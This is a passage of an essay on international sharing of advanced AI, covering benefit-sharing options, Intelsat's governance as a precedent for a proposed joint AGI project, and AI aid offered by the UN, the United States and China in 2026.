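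China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Romero. The Chinese government had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei wanted the United States to slow down while keeping China behind by restricting its access to chips. The New Indian Express contrasts this with a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses and the other player sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the trailing player comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, but cutting its chip supply does not end the sprint. If real governments behave like this, American developers could make everyone safer by showing Chinese developers what had gone wrong in American laboratories. Amodei's essay had three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such information.

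## Proposals for sharing advanced AI between states

A state gives up relatively little by sharing information about accidents. A state or coalition with a large lead in AI could also share the means of building it, the use of its finished systems, or the revenue from them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compares these possibilities and finds that people support sharing for very different reasons. Some want poor countries to grow faster or develop their own technology, while others want the sharing state to win allies.

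### What a leading state could share

Building AI requires computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods. Computing power is probably the easiest of these to share. Governments could pool it, as European countries pool money for particle physics at CERN, or a rich government could pay for developers in poorer countries to rent chips over the internet. Local engineers and companies would gain first, and might then build, for example, an AI farming adviser in a language the leading models handle badly.

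Sharing computing power demands more from recipients than other kinds of sharing, because chips are useless without electricity and engineers. Keeping engineers is hard too. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Sharing computing power is also the riskiest kind of sharing, because a recipient could train a dangerous model, and every new frontier developer adds to the pressure to skimp on safety. Renting out computing power is safer than handing over chips because the provider can watch for suspicious training runs and cut a customer off.

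A leader could instead share access to finished systems by subsidising them or charging poor countries less. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription would have taken at least a fifth of the average person's income in a low-income country. The people who gain most from cheap access already have a device, a connection and some training. In sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study found that 47% of city dwellers had internet access but only 12% of rural people did. Letting people download the model creates a greater security risk than keeping it on the leader's own computers.

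Money is the easiest benefit for recipients to use, and they can spend it on clinics or roads if they need those more than AI. A government could tax AI profits and increase its foreign aid, or several governments could set up a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends to other countries. Companies could also pay directly, as under the Windfall Clause. Sharing money creates little direct danger, although a government could spend it on chips. The main difficulty is getting rich countries to pay. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

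Dennis and colleagues also consider whether markets might make these proposals unnecessary. By the time they wrote, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times. This is good evidence about models that companies want to spread, but weaker evidence about a holder of decisive control, which might have strong reasons to keep its best systems to itself. Dennis and colleagues point out that states may be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their power.

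### What a leader owes and what it offers in a bargain

If a country's hospitals need an AI system to keep patients alive, the patients have a claim to it based on their need, even if their government refuses to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A leader in AI might also share it as part of a bargain. Atoms for Peace offered nuclear technology to countries that promised to use it peacefully, and Dennis and colleagues describe similar deals in which countries that accept AI safety rules receive access or money. A country that turns down such a deal has no claim to what the deal offered, unless it already had one.

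Sometimes sharing protects the giver. The United States shares data on the positions of satellites with other governments, including China's, because a collision could damage everybody's satellites. For the same reason, a state with advanced AI could share tools that stop computer attacks or detect new diseases. This kind of sharing is fairly reliable, since the giver would hurt itself by stopping, but it covers only dangers that the giver also faces.

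A leader that offers to trade something it already owes is presenting a duty as a bargain. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for a US-led joint project. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they trained no very large models without permission and did not attack members. In return, they would get a share of the profits, the right to buy access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

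The promise about sovereignty does not belong on that list. A country that trains a large model without permission does not lose its claim to be free from conquest, though others may defend themselves if the model endangers them. The draft would also ban all AI-related trade with countries that lost their good standing. If that ban included medicines, patients would suffer for their government's decision.

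If a country gives up its own programme because the leader promised it access, the leader owes it that access. A leader that banned other countries' programmes might owe them compensation under Nozick's principle, even if it had promised them nothing. Either duty would add to whatever the leader already owed.

### Whether to give up a national programme

Suppose a country can spend $20 billion on its own programme, with a 20% chance of building a system worth $200 billion to it. On average, the programme returns $40 billion, for a net gain of $20 billion. The leader offers the country guaranteed access worth $60 billion if it gives up the programme.

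That looks like a good deal, but the leader might break its promise. The country would then have no laboratory of its own, and its banks and hospitals would be cut off from a supplier they had come to rely on. If this would cost the country $30 billion, it should accept only if it thinks the leader is more than about 56% likely to keep its word.

A country deciding whether to accept a sharing deal has to judge how the leader will behave after it has pulled ahead, because most of the benefits would arrive then. When the two sides sign, the leader may still need the other country's engineers, factories or goodwill. Suppose that sharing costs the leader $5 billion a year, and that the other country's retaliation for a broken promise could cost it $8 billion. The leader then has a selfish reason to keep its word. If it later gains decisive control, retaliation might cost it only $1 billion, and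 it would save money by ending the sharing. The other country could not go back to its old plan either, because a new programme would start too far behind to catch up. A government that foresees this may refuse the deal today, even if the leader is sincere and both countries would gain from it.

Paying part of the price in advance would help. If the leader handed over half of the $60 billion upfront in forms it could not take back, such as cash, training and power stations, the other country would need to be only a little more than 33% sure of receiving the rest. But the leader would lose that half if the other country secretly continued its programme. The leader would therefore want inspections, which would have to detect a hidden programme without exposing everything else the country does.

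Dennis and colleagues note that in some models of AI races, sharing the technology itself could backfire. A country that had been too far behind to compete might decide to race once sharing brought it closer to the leader. Sharing money or medicines is less likely to have this effect than sharing chips or training methods.

### How Intelsat shared control

Other states would have less need to trust a leader if they owned part of the project and could physically stop it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for lessons in Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it invited other countries to join because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a private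 monopoly that served only rich countries.

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement to set up Intelsat, a jointly owned satellite network. Members put in capital and paid to use the satellites. They received a return on their investment and free access to the inventions and technical data. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

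The United States started with 60.1% of the votes because votes depended on expected use and Americans made the most international telephone calls. New members could dilute this share, but never below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions.

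The other members accepted American dominance partly because the United States had promised to negotiate permanent terms later. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40% of the votes on the board. Substantive decisions normally needed two thirds of the votes, so a member with 40% could still keep the others from reaching that total. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes, so the United States no longer had a guaranteed veto. Each state also had one vote in an assembly for general policy.

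Because investment shares followed actual use, the American stake kept shrinking. According to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a study by GAO, the American government's auditor, Intelsat had 139 member countries by 1996, and the company that represented the United States held 19% of the investment, still the largest single stake.

By then private satellites and undersea cables could do much of Intelsat's work, and American companies wanted to compete with it. Developing countries were the most reluctant to change Intelsat because they feared losing affordable telephone service. After the Cold War the United States also had less need to win them over, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its history shows that a dominant state will sometimes give up control gradually under rules it has agreed to. It also shows that a state that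 shares to gain influence may lose interest in sharing when it no longer needs that influence.

### A joint AI project on the same model

Forethought has based a plan for building AGI on this history. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Private companies would build the system under contract. The founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

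| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Proposed AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5% from others | Two thirds of votes, or all but three governors | Two thirds of votes and two thirds of founders |
| Members' own systems | Not allowed for regional networks | Allowed after consultation | No very large training runs without permission |

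The United States could make most decisions alone but would need support for major ones, such as when to deploy a model and what principles the model must follow. The other eight founders would together hold 15% of the equity, bringing the founders' total to 67%. If all nine agreed, they could settle any major question without any other votes.

Companies and later members could buy another 23%, but the companies would not vote. If companies bought all 23% and the two-thirds rule counted only shares with votes, the United States would have about 68% of the votes, enough to meet the rule by itself. The only remaining check would be that it had to persuade five other founders.

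The last 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally between countries and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and about 190 countries qualified, Malawi would receive roughly $400 million, or $18 per person, and India would receive about $9 billion, or $6 per person. These sums would be useful and would not depend on donors' yearly decisions, but they would give neither country much influence over the project.

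The plan includes safeguards against a broken promise. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. These safeguards are much better than a signed promise alone, but they would have to work when the United States had most to gain from defeating them, and a model has to be decrypted in some form before it can run. They would also protect only the founders, so a country like Malawi would have no power to shut down the data centres.

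The timing of the permanent terms is a more serious problem. Under the draft treaty, members would negotiate them within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so it made sense for the allies to accept poor terms and wait for better ones. An American lead in AI might grow instead, and the other members would then negotiate from a much weaker position. They would do better to insist on settling the permanent terms at the start.

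Ho and colleagues propose a more modest partnership, the Frontier AI Collaborative, to supply AI to people whom the market serves badly. It would not need a monopoly, so countries could benefit without giving up their own programmes. But it would have no power over a leader that refused to sell to it, and it could not reassure countries that feared that leader.

### Dependence, bans and votes

Dennis and colleagues define technological self-determination as a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own people's values and needs, without undue outside control. Sharing can reduce this capacity. A leader might supply AI on the condition that the recipient uses only its data centres and builds no competing models. Even without such conditions, a country that ran its schools and tax office on a foreign system would struggle to resist a threat to switch the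 system off. A leader could also restrict trade that would otherwise have happened, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions.

Most countries already depend on foreign suppliers for aircraft and medicines, which is tolerable because they can usually change suppliers. They could not do so if one actor had decisive control over advanced AI. Giving each recipient an older model to run on its own machines would partly remedy this. The model would not match the leader's best system, but if the leader cut off access, it could keep a tax office working while the government negotiated.

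Another objection is that the draft AI treaty would give countries outside the project no vote on the limits to their own programmes. Intelsat's permanent agreement required members to consult the organisation before building a rival international network, but the organisation could only make recommendations, and a member could leave at three months' notice. The AI treaty would forbid training runs above 10^27 operations without permission. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of that, so the limit would leave other countries a lot of room at first, but the project could lower it. Dennis and colleagues compare the ban to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose restrictions countries accepted for the sake of safety, but which has left a lasting inequality that they increasingly resent.

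A ban could be justified while nobody else knows how to build such systems safely. That justification would no longer hold if the project learned how to make them safe and others could prove they were using the same methods. The treaty should therefore specify what a country has to demonstrate before it may build its own system, and somebody outside the project should judge whether the country has done so. Otherwise the project could keep its monopoly long after the danger had passed.

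Poor countries have little say in these arrangements. According to a United Nations count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries took part in none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. In the 1960s the United States kept the Intelsat negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. Forethought admits that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by a single country.

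Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that sharing is on course to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They compare it to medicine, where poor countries supply genetic material for research but usually don't get a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that a country such as India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, could use its size to demand better terms. A country without such a large market, such as Malawi, could negotiate jointly with others, as European countries did over Intelsat. Countries would have to apply this pressure early, because an actor with decisive control over advanced AI might not need access to their markets.

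### What governments offered in 2026

Governments offered far less in 2026 than these plans would require. A good test of their offers is whether a poor country would still receive the help if it bought a rival's technology or voted against the giver at the United Nations. The giver's motive is less important, because a government that helps only to protect its reputation can still fulfil its duty.

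By this test, the United Nations came closest to organising how a duty would be carried out. In February its Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund's help need not depend on a country's loyalty to Washington or Beijing. But $3 billion is less than 50 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries, and contributions would be voluntary. Because the duty falls on everyone collectively, each government could easily leave it to the others, which is the problem David Miller warned about.

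The American AI Exports Program is mainly a trade measure. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 to promote packages of chips, models, security and applications made by American companies, with government loans and guarantees to help sell them. The order's stated aims were to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. Buyers may still benefit a great deal. A government subsidy that let a poor country's clinics afford a package, with no political conditions attached, would count towards fulfilling a positive duty, but an ordinary loan to a rich buyer would not.

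The United States had earlier made an offer closer to aid. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2024 its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. That would be less than two cents per person in those countries, but people keep the skills they gain from training even if a supplier later cuts off access.

China also combines help with influence. It made shared benefits a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and promised to support AI infrastructure in poorer countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, partly as a way to help those countries build their own capacity. Training and equipment would count as help that a country was owed if the country could keep them after a dispute with Beijing, but providing systems that China could switch off would be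 closer to influence.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign health ministry could therefore use a restricted model on Chinese computers without a licence, but might need one to install it in its own data centre. Preventing misuse is one of the commerce ministry's stated aims and a legitimate reason for the rule, but the rule would also make other countries more dependent on China. The draft exempts technology already released as open source. For a country that wants AI it can keep, the models that Chinese companies give away may be more useful than any agreement between the two governments.
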